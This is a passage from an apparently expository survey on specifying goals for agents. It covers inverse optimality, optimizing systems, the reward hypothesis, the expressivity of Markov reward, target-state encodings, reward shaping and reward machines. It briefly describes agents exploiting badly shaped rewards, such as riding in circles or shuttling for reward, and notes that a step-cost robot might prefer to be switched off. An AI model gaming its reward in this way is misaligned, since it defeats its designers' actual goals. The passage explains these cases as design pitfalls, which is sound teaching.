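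It depends even more on which costs the modeller allows. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that every linear system with a feedback law that depends only on the current state is optimal for some quadratic cost, if the cost may include a product of the state and the action. For the thermostat, let the cost of each step be (u + kx)², which contains the product 2kxu. The rule u = −kx then has zero cost at every step, so no other rule can do better. This works for every gain k, including 2.5, where the temperature swings further and further from 20. The cost only restates the rule, so a cost of this kind could also fit a system with no target.

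The same behaviour can be optimal for different costs, which limits what an observer can learn about a goal from behaviour. A thermostat with a gain of 0.5 is optimal for both x² + 2u² and (u + 0.5x)², so an observer can't tell which cost is the right description by watching it in the original room. If someone doubles the power of the heating unit, so that x′ = x + 2u, an agent that minimises the first cost would change its rule to u = −0.366x, since it now needs less effort, while an agent that minimises the second would keep u = −0.5x. To tell the two apart, the observer needs to see the system in changed conditions or know something about how it works inside.

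The same ambiguity appears in the other direction, when someone starts with a reward and looks for a set point. Rolf and Asada study choices made in a single step, where an agent sees a context c and picks an action a. They show that one can rewrite any continuous reward function, to any desired accuracy, in the form

r(c, a) = −‖h(c) − f(a)‖² + e₁(c) + e₂(a).

Here h(c) is the goal that the context suggests and f(a) is the outcome of the action, so the first term penalises the distance between them. The other two terms account for the remainder.

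There are infinitely many ways to do the rewriting, so this result doesn't show that every reward-sum goal hides a target. Take the reward r = 2ca, where c and a are single numbers. It equals −(c − a)² + c² + a², which suggests that the action a should match c, but it also equals −(2c − a/2)² + 4c² + a²/4, which suggests that a should be 4c. The reward favours neither action. If c is positive, a larger action always earns more reward, and the leftover term in a pushes the agent past the supposed target. Rolf and Asada deal with the ambiguity by choosing the version with the smallest leftover terms. This gives a useful summary of the reward, but the target is an achievable end only if the leftover terms don't outweigh it.

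### Optimisation as robust movement towards a target

*The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system only by whether the whole physical system moves robustly towards a small target set from a wide range of starting points, so applying the definition doesn't require finding a hidden cost. The essay calls this range the *basin of attraction*, and mathematicians who study dynamical systems call the target set an attractor. For the thermostat with a gain of 0.5, the basin is a wide range of temperatures and the target set is a narrow band around 20°C.

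The essay gives the example of a short program that computes the square root of 2 by starting with a guess x and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next adjustments bring it back towards the answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such interference. Only some starting guesses, called the basin, lead to the square root of 2, although the essay treats any number as a possible starting point. A guess of −1 leads to the negative root. With the essay's step size, a guess of 30 leads to about −78 and then to about 1,800, the same growing overshoot as in a badly tuned thermostat.

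The definition also excludes billiard balls. They come to rest, but moving one changes where they all end up, so they have no small set of final positions to which they return. It excludes a bottle cap too, because the cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't bring back a molecule that has got out. A planner's fixed list of actions may similarly fail to reach its target if someone moves an object halfway through, whereas a proper policy still reaches the target from wherever the disturbance leaves it.

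Flint's definition is broader than that of Rosenblueth and colleagues. A ball in a valley has no energy source and receives no error signal, but Flint counts it as a weak optimizing system. Adding a robot whose goal is to keep the ball at the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. It also makes the system fragile in a new way, since a small change to the robot's memory could disable the robot or give it a different destination for the ball. *The ground of optimization* uses the term *retargetability* for how easily a small change can redirect a system to a different target. A thermostat with a dial is retargetable, but a valley isn't, because moving its lowest point requires reshaping the terrain.

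A critical review published with the essay objects that the definition leaves out learning. The review holds that an agent must be able to steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without that requirement, a discussion of the dangers of optimisation would have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming as well as AI, although these need very different remedies. The objection is fair if the aim is to define an agent. Flint explicitly treats goal-directed agents as a narrower class, but says little about what distinguishes them except that the agent can be separated from the thing it acts on.

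The review also objects to the sharp line between target states and all others, since agents usually prefer some outcomes to others by degrees. In one of the essay's own examples, a person working to make money, together with the surrounding economy, counts as an optimizing system whose target is a high bank balance. The essay concedes that the balance has no upper limit, so there is no fixed point, only a continuous gradient. A goal of travelling as fast as possible raises the same problem, because a higher speed would always be better.

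A repair that replaces the target set with a score, and requires the system to keep raising it despite disturbances, would let almost any system qualify. An observer who is free to choose the score can find one that the system raises, just as the cost (u + kx)² makes every thermostat optimal. Entropy, for instance, tends to rise in every closed physical system. A fixed target set leaves the observer less freedom, but the observer still has to decide which variables to include and how small the target must be. For example, the temperature of a metal bar that is hot at one end reliably evens out, so an observer who describes the bar by its temperatures alone would have to count it as an optimizing system.

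## What sums of reward can express

A reward-sum goal is incomplete until the designer decides how to add up the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … along a history. There are three common rules:

- *Total reward* is r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …, with equal weight on every step.
- *Discounted reward* is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ below 1.
- *Average reward* is the limit of (r₀ + … + r_N−1) / N as the number of steps N grows.

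The choice matters because these rules can rank the same options differently:

| Rewards | Total after 100 steps | Discounted (γ = 0.9) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lump: 12 on the first step, then nothing | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Steady: 1 on every step | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Late: nothing for five steps, then 2 on every step | 190 | 11.8 | 2 |

Discounting ranks the lump first and the steady stream last, while averaging ranks the late stream first and the lump last. Over an endless run, two of the totals are infinite, so we can't compare them directly. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) instead prefer the option whose running total moves ahead at some step and then stays ahead. In this example, the order stops changing after 13 steps, with the late stream first and the lump last. This rule agrees with the average whenever the averages differ. It can also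 rank streams with equal averages, such as two that both settle at 1 per step after one of them has collected a bonus.

### The Bellman equation

The planner's equation for the lowest expected cost has a counterpart for discounted reward. If V(s) is the value of state s, then

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

In the five-cell corridor, where the robot earns 1 for each step in cell 4, the equation gives V(4) = 1 + 0.9 × V(4), so V(4) = 10. The robot earns nothing in cell 3, which is one step away, so V(3) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. In larger problems, a program can start with any guess for V and apply the equation repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Solving a problem through the values of its later stages is called *dynamic programming*.

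The equation works only if the reward depends solely on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Researchers call this a *Markov reward*. Suppose the robot gets its unit of reward in cell 4 only if it has visited cell 0 since its last reward. Cell 3 then has no single value, because a robot that has made that visit is one step from a reward, while one that hasn't must first go back to cell 0. Without a richer description of the state, the program would have to store a value for each history rather than for each of the five cells, and there are about 3.5 billion sequences of 20 actions.

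With a Markov reward and discounting, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and involves no randomness. This makes planning much easier, but it limits the goals that such a reward can express. If the only good policies for a goal need memory or random choices, no Markov reward on the same states can make them the only optimal policies.

### The reward hypothesis

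In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which says that every goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single numerical reward. If it's true, target-state goals are a special case of reward-sum goals.

Whether a sum of rewards can express a goal depends on what counts as expressing it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that the question is trivial if a goal is a single desired policy. For any policy without randomness, the designer can give a reward of 1 for the action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other. Like the cost (u + kx)² for the thermostat, this reward only restates the rule. Skalse and Abate therefore require the reward to rank all policies correctly. They add that the ranking of imperfect policies matters in practice because learning programs rarely find the best one in a complex environment.

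Bowling and colleagues start from a person's preferences over histories, without specifying an environment. The person also compares *lotteries*, such as an even chance of one history or another. One policy is at least as good as another if, beyond some history length, the lottery it produces is always at least as good. They proved that a Markov reward can represent such preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that these four conditions hold exactly when some utility function gives better lotteries a higher expected utility.

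*Completeness* requires that, for any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good. Someone who thinks that justice and mercy can't be compared violates it. Incomparability differs from indifference because a slight improvement to one option would make an indifferent person prefer it, but might not sway someone who finds the options incomparable.

*Transitivity* rules out cycles of preference. Suppose a delivery robot follows the majority preference of three users. From best to worst, the first ranks the delivery spots desk, shelf, door; the second ranks them shelf, door, desk; and the third ranks them door, desk, shelf. By two votes to one, the desk beats the shelf, the shelf beats the door and the door beats the desk, so no assignment of numbers to the three spots can represent the majority preference.

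*Independence* requires that if A is better than B, it stays better when both are mixed with the same third option in the same proportions. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with constraints can violate this requirement. Suppose the robot has a fast policy that delivers 10 parcels a day with a 10% risk of collision, and a careful one that delivers 4 with no risk. Its owner wants as many deliveries as possible with a risk of at most 5%, so the careful policy is better. If each policy is mixed with a 50% chance of staying in the dock all day, the fast mixture delivers 5 parcels on average at a permitted 5% risk, while the careful mixture delivers only 2, so the fast mixture is better.

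*Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. The Everest planners violate it because they rank policies by probability of success and use cost only to break ties. Let A be a cheap successful climb, B an expensive successful climb and C a fatal fall. Any mixture with a chance of C is worse than B, and A alone is better than B, so no mixture is exactly as good as B. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops a separate theory for such strict priorities. Kolobov and colleagues nonetheless found that a large enough finite penalty for failure gives the same optimal policies in any one problem. A single reward can therefore give the right policies for that problem, even though it can't match the planners' preferences over every possible lottery.

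*Temporal γ-indifference* is the new condition, and it makes the reward Markov. Take a step t and two possible futures, A and B. Putting t in front of both must multiply the difference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every pair of futures:

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) [ u(A) − u(B) ].

Rearranging shows that u(t then A) − γ(t)u(A) is the same number whatever A is. If we call that number r(t), we get

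u(t then A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A),

which is the recursion behind the Bellman equation. A taste for variety breaks this condition. Someone who wants a different lunch each day prefers curry tomorrow if they have soup today, and soup tomorrow if they have curry today. Today's lunch can reverse the ranking of tomorrow's, which no factor between 0 and 1 can do.

The preferences also determine how the sum discounts later rewards. If a step is worth 1 on its own and 1.9 when taken twice in a row, its discount factor is 0.9. A factor of 1 at every step gives total or average reward, and a factor of 0 makes everything after that step irrelevant. The theorem lets the factor vary from step to step, so preferences can meet all five conditions and still not fit the standard MDP, which has one constant factor. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives the same variable discount from preference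 conditions proposed by Pitis in 2019.

### Sets of acceptable policies

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, take the environment as given and let a designer list the acceptable policies. They consider only policies without randomness. In their main definition, a reward expresses this list if all the acceptable policies have the same value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower value.

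For some lists of acceptable policies, no Markov reward makes every policy on the list better than all the others. One example is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. The list has four policies, one for each direction.

The simplest case has two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, a and b. The policy ab takes action a in state 1 and action b in state 2. The designer accepts ab and ba but not aa or bb, a pattern logicians call "exclusive or".

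Suppose that the actions have no effect on which state comes next. Let w₁ and w₂ be the expected discounted numbers of steps spent in states 1 and 2, which are then the same for every policy. The values of the mixed policies are

V(ab) = w₁ r(1, a) + w₂ r(2, b) and V(ba) = w₁ r(1, b) + w₂ r(2, a).

Their sum contains each of the four rewards once, and so does the sum for the uniform policies:

V(ab) + V(ba) = V(aa) + V(bb).

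If both mixed policies were better than both uniform ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no reward can express this task. The same proof works for average reward if w₁ and w₂ stand for the shares of time spent in each state.

Abel and colleagues show that reward can't express the task even if the designer may choose the transitions or the discount factor. If a policy isn't optimal, changing its action in some single state gives a policy that is at least as good. Changing one action in ab or ba gives a uniform policy, which the task requires to be worse, so both mixed policies would have to be optimal. But then both actions would be optimal in both states, and the uniform policies would be optimal too.

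Whether a reward can express a list of acceptable policies can also depend on how strictly we define success. Suppose that every policy except bb is acceptable. If the acceptable policies must have equal values, the equation gives bb that value too, so no reward can express the list. If they only have to be better than the rest, a reward of 1 for action a and 0 for action b works, because it ranks aa first, ab and ba in the middle and bb last. Even under this looser standard, no reward can express "exclusive or".

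A policy's value is the sum of the rewards, weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state. A computer can therefore look for a suitable reward by solving a set of linear inequalities. It only has to compare acceptable policies with unacceptable ones that differ from them in a single state. The algorithm by Abel and colleagues runs in polynomial time and either returns a reward or reports that none exists.

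"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" also reports tests on random lists of policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the settings tested, some lists could not be expressed by any reward, and this became more common as the policies on a list became less alike. The paper also proves that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without any single reward that works in both. A designer who is unsure which environment the agent will face may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward.

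### Other languages for goals

Skalse and Abate show that a single Markov reward can represent a goal that combines several rewards, such as rewards for speed and safety, only if the goal is a fixed weighting of them. Except in trivial cases, a Markov reward therefore can't express the goal of maximising whichever of two rewards is lower. It also can't express most attitudes to risk, such as preferring a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, and it typically can't express goals about what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start".

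Several rewards kept separate can express more goals than a single reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some combination of separate Markov rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies. For "exclusive or", one reward could count uses of a and the other uses of b. If the designer requires each discounted count to be at least the smaller of w₁ and w₂, the mixed policies pass and the uniform ones fail.

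Abel and Ho compare goal languages by the range of goals they can express and by how easily a program can work with them. Part of their comparison is as follows:

| Goal language | What the designer specifies | Suits dynamic programming? | Range compared with Markov reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | a number for each step | yes | same |
| Average reward | a number for each step, averaged over time | yes | wider |
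| Constrained | a reward to maximise and limits on others | yes | wider |
| Lexicographic | several rewards in strict order of priority | no | wider |
| Satisficing | a standard for what is good enough | unknown | wider |
| First-order logic | a condition on states, as in classical planning | yes | same |
| Temporal logic | a condition on the whole history | yes | wider |
| Reward programs | a program that computes rewards | varies | wider |

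"Wider" is best read as "includes some goals that Markov reward doesn't". *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares every pair among 17 ways of specifying goals and shows that switching from one to another can lose some goals while gaining others. Average reward is unaffected by differences that occur only early in a run, which discounted reward can capture. Temporal logic gives each history only a pass or a fail, so in a world without chance it can't put three non-random policies in strict order. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive languages they studied are too hard to optimise in general.

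They also proved that discounted Markov rewards can't produce some rankings that temporal logic can express. For example, suppose the five-cell robot starts in cell 3 and at each step moves right with probability p, and otherwise stays put. It is certain to reach cell 4 eventually if p is above zero, however small, but never reaches it if p is zero. Under the goal "eventually be in cell 4", all positive values of p therefore rank equally, and above zero. A discounted return changes continuously with p, so if it were the same for every positive p, it would also be the same at zero. No discounted Markov reward on these states can therefore reproduce the ranking, but an undiscounted total with one unit of reward for arriving can.

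### Objections and the richer-state reply

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the reward hypothesis among assumptions the field should treat with more care. They recommend that researchers learn what the five conditions exclude and stay open to other ways of describing goals.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that the goals of living things violate two of the theorem's conditions. Against completeness, they say that evolution fills different niches with organisms that nobody can rank on one scale, such as grass and grasshoppers. This seems a weak objection, because the theorem is about the preferences of one agent or designer and doesn't require a ranking of species.

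Their case against independence is stronger. Many bodily variables have lethal limits, so an animal may need to gather food while keeping its risk of death at or below a set level, like the delivery robot with its 5% limit. The best policy for such a goal may be random. If the robot tosses a coin each day to choose between its fast and careful policies, it averages 7 parcels at exactly 5% risk, which is better than either of the permitted non-random policies. No Markov reward can make random choice necessary, because some non-random policy always does at least as well.

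Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, propose dropping reward altogether. Their planner maximises the probability κ of achieving a goal before breaking a constraint:

κ(s) = max over a of [ f₁(s, a) + f₂(s, a) Σ P(s′ | s, a) κ(s′) ].

Here f₁ is the probability that the current step achieves the goal without breaking a constraint, and f₂ is the probability that it does neither. This equation has the same form as the one in Bowling and colleagues' theorem, with f₁ as the reward and f₂ as a variable discount factor, so it isn't a counterexample to the reward hypothesis. Ringstrom and Schrater mainly object that value functions are hard to interpret and to reuse when goals change. Their planner also records where and when each policy is likely to succeed or fail, so it can combine policies for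 new tasks.

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that many counterexamples disappear if the state contains more information. In the "exclusive or" task, the state could include the agent's last action in the other state, and the reward could then favour the opposite action. Bowling and colleagues give a similar reply for a goal that penalises variable returns. Suppose the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to take 0 or 1 more, and the designer scores policies by the mean return minus three times the variance. Always taking 1 scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Taking the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1 and scores 1, but the agent can do this only if its state includes the first reward.

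Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add just one quantity to the state, a running total of past reward called the *stock*. Suppose the five-cell robot collects one unit per step in cell 4 and its designer wants the final total to be between 3 and 5. The robot needs both the cell number and the stock to determine when to leave. The designer can give a new reward of +1 when the stock rises from 2 to 3 and −1 when it rises from 5 to 6. Without discounting, these rewards add up to 1 if the final total is in the range and 0 otherwise. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent that could obtain various scores in the video game Pong, which they specified through the stock.

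Richer states make planning and learning harder. The corridor has five states, but adding a stock of 0 to 5 or "more than 5" raises that to 35. Some goals need far more memory, and learning a policy that depends on the whole history can be intractable. Ávila Pires and colleagues also show that ordinary dynamic programming can't optimise some goals even with the stock added. Their method tracks the whole probability distribution of returns, while ordinary dynamic programming needs only the average.

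The reward hypothesis also loses most of its content when the state contains the whole history. If someone's preferences meet the first four conditions, they have a utility function u over histories, and the designer can set the reward for step t after history h to u(h then t) − u(h). These rewards add up to the utility of the full history, so the fifth condition is unnecessary. But the designer must already know the utility of every history to write down the reward, and Bowling and colleagues note that a limited agent or observer may be unable to compute the reward.

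A richer state also doesn't fix violations of the other four conditions. The delivery robot's 5% limit applies to its risk across all the ways the day might go, so a record of what has happened so far can't turn that limit into a reward. The same is true for an employee who needs at least a 95% chance of reaching work on time and doesn't care about improving it further. Subramani and colleagues prove that assigning a number to each complete history and taking the average can't, in general, express this kind of threshold. If one history gets a higher number than the others, the average keeps rising as that history becomes more likely, even after its probability passes the threshold.

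## Translating target states into rewards and back

Many planning and learning programs accept only rewards, so a designer who wants an agent to reach a target has to translate that goal into numbers. Each way of doing this is an *encoding*. Four are common:

- *Arrival probability* gives a reward of 1 when the agent first reaches the target and nothing at any other time, without discounting. The expected return is the probability of ever arriving.
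- *Discounted arrival* gives the same reward but discounts it, and the run then stops. Arriving at step k is worth γᵏ.
- *Step cost* charges 1 for every step until the run ends, without discounting.
- *Time at target* gives a reward of 1 for every step spent in the target set, usually with discounting.

A planner that minimises cost can also be made to maximise the probability of reaching a target. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) does this by setting the cost of entering the target to −1 and every other cost to 0.

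A target set alone doesn't determine how much a faster success is worth, how much risk of failure is acceptable, or whether the agent should stay. Each encoding settles these questions in its own way:

| Encoding | Speed | Risk of failure | Staying at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival probability | doesn't matter | as low as possible | doesn't matter |
| Discounted arrival | each step of delay multiplies the reward by γ | acceptable if it saves enough time | doesn't matter |
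| Step cost | each step of delay costs 1 | depends on the price of failure | doesn't matter |
| Time at target | earlier arrival earns more | acceptable if it saves enough time | earns more reward |

Suppose the target set contains two cells, A and B. The robot can reach A in one step, but it slides out one step later and can never return to the target set. It needs five steps to reach B, where it can stay. A and B score equally on arrival probability, and A scores higher under a step penalty. With γ = 0.9, A also scores higher on discounted arrival (0.9 to 0.59), but B scores higher on time at target (5.9 to 0.9).

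The encodings also differ in how they treat uncertain arrival times. A route that always takes 10 steps and one that takes either 1 or 19, with equal probability, both average 10 steps, so step cost ranks them equally. Discounted arrival with γ = 0.9 gives the uncertain route 0.52 and the steady one 0.35, because the gain from arriving very early outweighs the loss from arriving very late. Koenig and Liu (2000), in *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, therefore interpret discounting as a model of agents that are optimistic in the face of uncertainty.

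*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) uses discounted arrival to translate classical planning goals into rewards. It adds an "exit" action that ends the run, and it rewards the agent for exiting in a goal state. Discounting then makes the agent look for the shortest plan. This works if the goal is a single fact. If the goal has several facts, the formula adds up a reward for each one that holds, so an agent can earn part of the reward by exiting early. Suppose a goal has two facts, one already true and the other taking ten steps to achieve. With γ = 0.9, exiting immediately earns 1, while finishing the task earns 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.70. The designer can fix this by giving the reward only when all the facts hold.

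### A short risky route and a long safe one

Suppose an agent can choose between two routes to its target. The short route takes two steps and succeeds with probability 0.8. Otherwise it ends in failure after the second step. The long route takes ten steps and always succeeds. If D is the price of failure, the first three encodings compare the routes as follows:

| Encoding | Short route | Long route | The short route is better if |
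|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival probability | 0.8 | 1 | never |
| Discounted arrival | 0.8γ² | γ¹⁰ | γ is below about 0.972 |
| Step cost | 2 + 0.2D | 10 | D is below 40 |

When arrival is discounted, the short route is better if 0.8γ² is greater than γ¹⁰, or equivalently if γ⁸ is less than 0.8. It is better at γ = 0.9, where it scores 0.65 and the long route scores 0.35, but worse at γ = 0.99, where it scores 0.78 and the long route scores 0.90.

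Rewarding time at the target gives the same threshold if the agent can stay there forever, because arriving at step k then gives a total discounted reward of γᵏ/(1 − γ). Averaging the reward over an endless run gives 0.8 for the short route and 1 for the long route, so the long route is better. If the run lasts exactly N steps and rewards have equal weight, the short route yields 0.8(N − 2) on average and the long route yields N − 10, so the short route is better for runs of 10 to 41 steps.

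With step costs, the designer has to decide what happens after a failure. If failure ends the run with no extra penalty (D = 0), a quick failure can score higher than a slow success. The five-cell robot would score higher by falling down a staircase one step away than by walking four steps to its target, and for the same reason it might prefer to be switched off. If the agent may also give up and take the penalty D, as Kolobov and colleagues propose, it gives up immediately when D is below 2.5, takes the short route when D is between 2.5 and 40, and takes the long route when D is above 40.

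The designer could instead keep penalizing a failed agent by 1 per step forever. Without discounting, the short route then has an infinite expected penalty, so the agent takes the long one. With discounting, the total penalty is (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) for arriving at step k and 1/(1 − γ) for never arriving. This ranks the routes the same way as a discounted reward for arrival, so the threshold is again 0.972.

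### Why no single discount factor is enough

In any one problem, the agent prioritizes the probability of success if D is high enough or γ is close enough to 1. But Freire and Delgado (2017) proved in *GUBS* that no fixed D or γ ensures this in every environment. For example, with D = 60, the agent takes the long route if the short one succeeds 80% of the time, but not if it succeeds 90% of the time. With γ = 0.99, the agent takes the short route if it succeeds more than about 92.3% of the time.

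Maximising the probability of arrival works in every environment, but it puts no limit on how much an agent will give up for a tiny gain in safety, as with the Everest climbers. In Freire and Delgado's example, a person can cross a river by a bridge 10,000 metres upstream or swim and risk drifting into a waterfall. Even if swimming from 9,000 metres upstream is almost perfectly safe, a planner using this rule sends the person another kilometre to the bridge.

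Freire and Delgado propose a compromise that scores a history by a utility u(C), which falls as the total cost C rises, and adds a bonus K if the history reaches the target. The utility stays within a fixed range, so if K is larger than the width of that range, every successful history scores higher than every failed one, whatever the costs.

This doesn't mean that the agent maximises its probability of success. Suppose that u(C) = e^(−0.1C), which has a range of 1, that each step costs 1, and that a failed agent accumulates cost forever, so its utility is 0. The short route scores 0.8(e^(−0.2) + K), or 0.655 + 0.8K, and the long route scores e^(−1) + K, or 0.368 + K. If K = 1.2, which exceeds the range of u, any success is better than any failure, but the short route still scores higher, at 1.61 to 1.57. If K = 0, the score is discounted arrival with a discount factor of e^(−0.1), or about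 0.905. The disadvantage of Freire and Delgado's method is that the best action can depend on the cost so far, so the planner has to include that cost in the state.

A learning program usually doesn't know the transition probabilities, so a designer may not be able to work out which discount factor is high enough. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore call a translation *optimality-preserving* if every policy that is optimal under the translated goal is also optimal under the original one, whatever the transition probabilities. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, point out that no translation of "reach the target" into discounted rewards is optimality-preserving. No such translation even guarantees that nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

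Discounting is the obstacle to translating a target state into a reward, since an undiscounted reward of 1 on arrival preserves the goal exactly. Average reward also works if the agent never leaves the target state once it arrives. A reward of 1 per step there makes the expected average reward equal to the probability of arrival.

Palasamudram and colleagues use no rewards and instead estimate the probability of reaching the target directly, with a tolerance that shrinks at each stage. An environment with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, so the best probability these policies achieve is separated from the next best by a gap. In the two-route example, the gap is 0.2. Once the tolerance is smaller than the gap, any of these policies within the tolerance of the best is optimal. Because the tolerance eventually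 shrinks below the gap, the designer doesn't need to know the gap's size in advance.

### Potential-based shaping

An agent rewarded only on arrival has little to guide it on the way, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress. This practice, called *reward shaping*, can accidentally change the goal. Klassen (2016) quotes a report by Randløv and Alstrøm on teaching an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal, in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

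Klassen reproduces the problem in a row of states where each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step toward the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1. An agent that moves back and forth gains 1 per round trip, so with enough time it collects more reward than it would by reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to prevent such loops. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds

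F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. In Klassen's example, the potential could rise by 3 from each state to the next. A step forward would then earn an extra 3 and a step back would lose 3, so shuttling would earn nothing extra and the agent would still pay for every step.

To see why this works in general, add up the extra rewards over a run of N steps. Each potential along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

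γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

In an endless run with discounting, the first term shrinks to zero as N grows. The second depends only on where the agent starts, so it changes every return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

With such a potential, the five-cell robot can choose well by looking only one step ahead. Suppose the original reward is 1 per step in cell 4, with γ = 0.9, and each cell's potential is its value under that reward. In cell 3, a move to the right then earns 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, staying earns −0.9 and a move to the left earns −1.71. In every cell, the best action earns exactly 0 and any worse action immediately earns a negative reward.

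In the three-state world described earlier, the designer gave the agent a reward for every step it spent at an instrumental goal, and the agent stayed there. If the designer had used the size of that reward as a potential instead, the agent would have gained that amount on entering the state and lost it on leaving, so it would have had no new reason to stay.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A designer who knows the environment can safely make more changes. In the five-cell corridor, for example, an extra penalty for moving left out of cell 3 leaves the best policy optimal, because that policy never makes that move. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task.

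When a run ends, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) no longer disappears, so shaping can change which choice is best. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which the agent chooses between two terminal states. One earns 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the other earns 100 and has a potential of 10. From a starting state with potential 0, shaping changes these rewards to 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the state that earns 0 whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10. To prevent this, Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever a run ends, including any state in which a time limit cuts it off.

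Shaping of this kind affects how an agent learns without changing what it should learn. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that uses the potentials as its initial value estimates. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful applications of reinforcement learning to robots have instead used simpler shaping rewards, which may change what the agent should learn. How a goal is encoded as reward can also affect learning speed. Koenig and Simmons (1996) found in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration* that penalizing each action can make exploration far easier.

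### Reward machines

Goals about the whole history need memory as well as rewards. A planner can supply the memory by adding a flag to the state, as in the example of moving objects B and C. *Reward machines* are a general way to add memory to rewards. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines one as a finite set of machine states, with rules that specify how events in the world move the machine from one state to another and what reward the agent gets.

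Their main example is a robot that has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any of the decorations in the building:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | robot reaches the coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | robot breaks a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | robot reaches the office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | robot breaks a decoration | End | 0 |

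The robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching the office only if it has already collected the coffee, so the reward isn't Markov if the state is only the robot's position. It becomes Markov if the state includes both the position and the machine state, and ordinary algorithms then apply.

The same method works for the version of the five-cell robot that earns a unit in cell 4 only if it has visited cell 0 since its last reward. The machine needs two states, "visited" and "not visited". With γ = 0.9, cell 3 is worth 1.58 if the robot has visited cell 0 and 0.84 if it hasn't.

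Designers don't have to write these machines by hand. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* traces the automatic translation of history-dependent rewards into ordinary MDPs to 1996 work by Bacchus and colleagues. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) compiles goals written in a temporal logic for measured quantities into reward machines. Policies that maximise the resulting reward satisfy the original goal with probability 1, provided that some policy can.

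A reward machine has a fixed amount of memory, so it can count visits to a cell up to five, for example, but can't keep an unlimited count. Goals that create many obligations at once can also exhaust its memory. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) describes extensions that add counters or other forms of memory. With two or more counters, a machine can compute anything a computer program can.

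A reward machine turns a goal about histories into the goal of reaching a particular machine state, but the designer still has to choose how to encode that goal. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses one machine state for success and another for unrecoverable failure. If the coffee robot's reward is discounted, the robot may accept some risk of breaking a decoration to save a few steps, as in the two-route example. Average reward avoids this problem. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows that every goal in linear temporal logic can be translated into average reward while preserving optimality if the designer uses a reward machine, but that this is not possible in general without one.

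Splitting a goal into stages can also add requirements that weren't in the original goal. In one of the learning methods that Toro Icarte and colleagues tested, the robot learns a separate policy for each stage and gets a bonus for completing that stage. Because the bonus is discounted over time, the robot learns to fetch coffee from the nearest station, even if a station further away would make the whole trip shorter.

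### From discounted rewards to a shortest path

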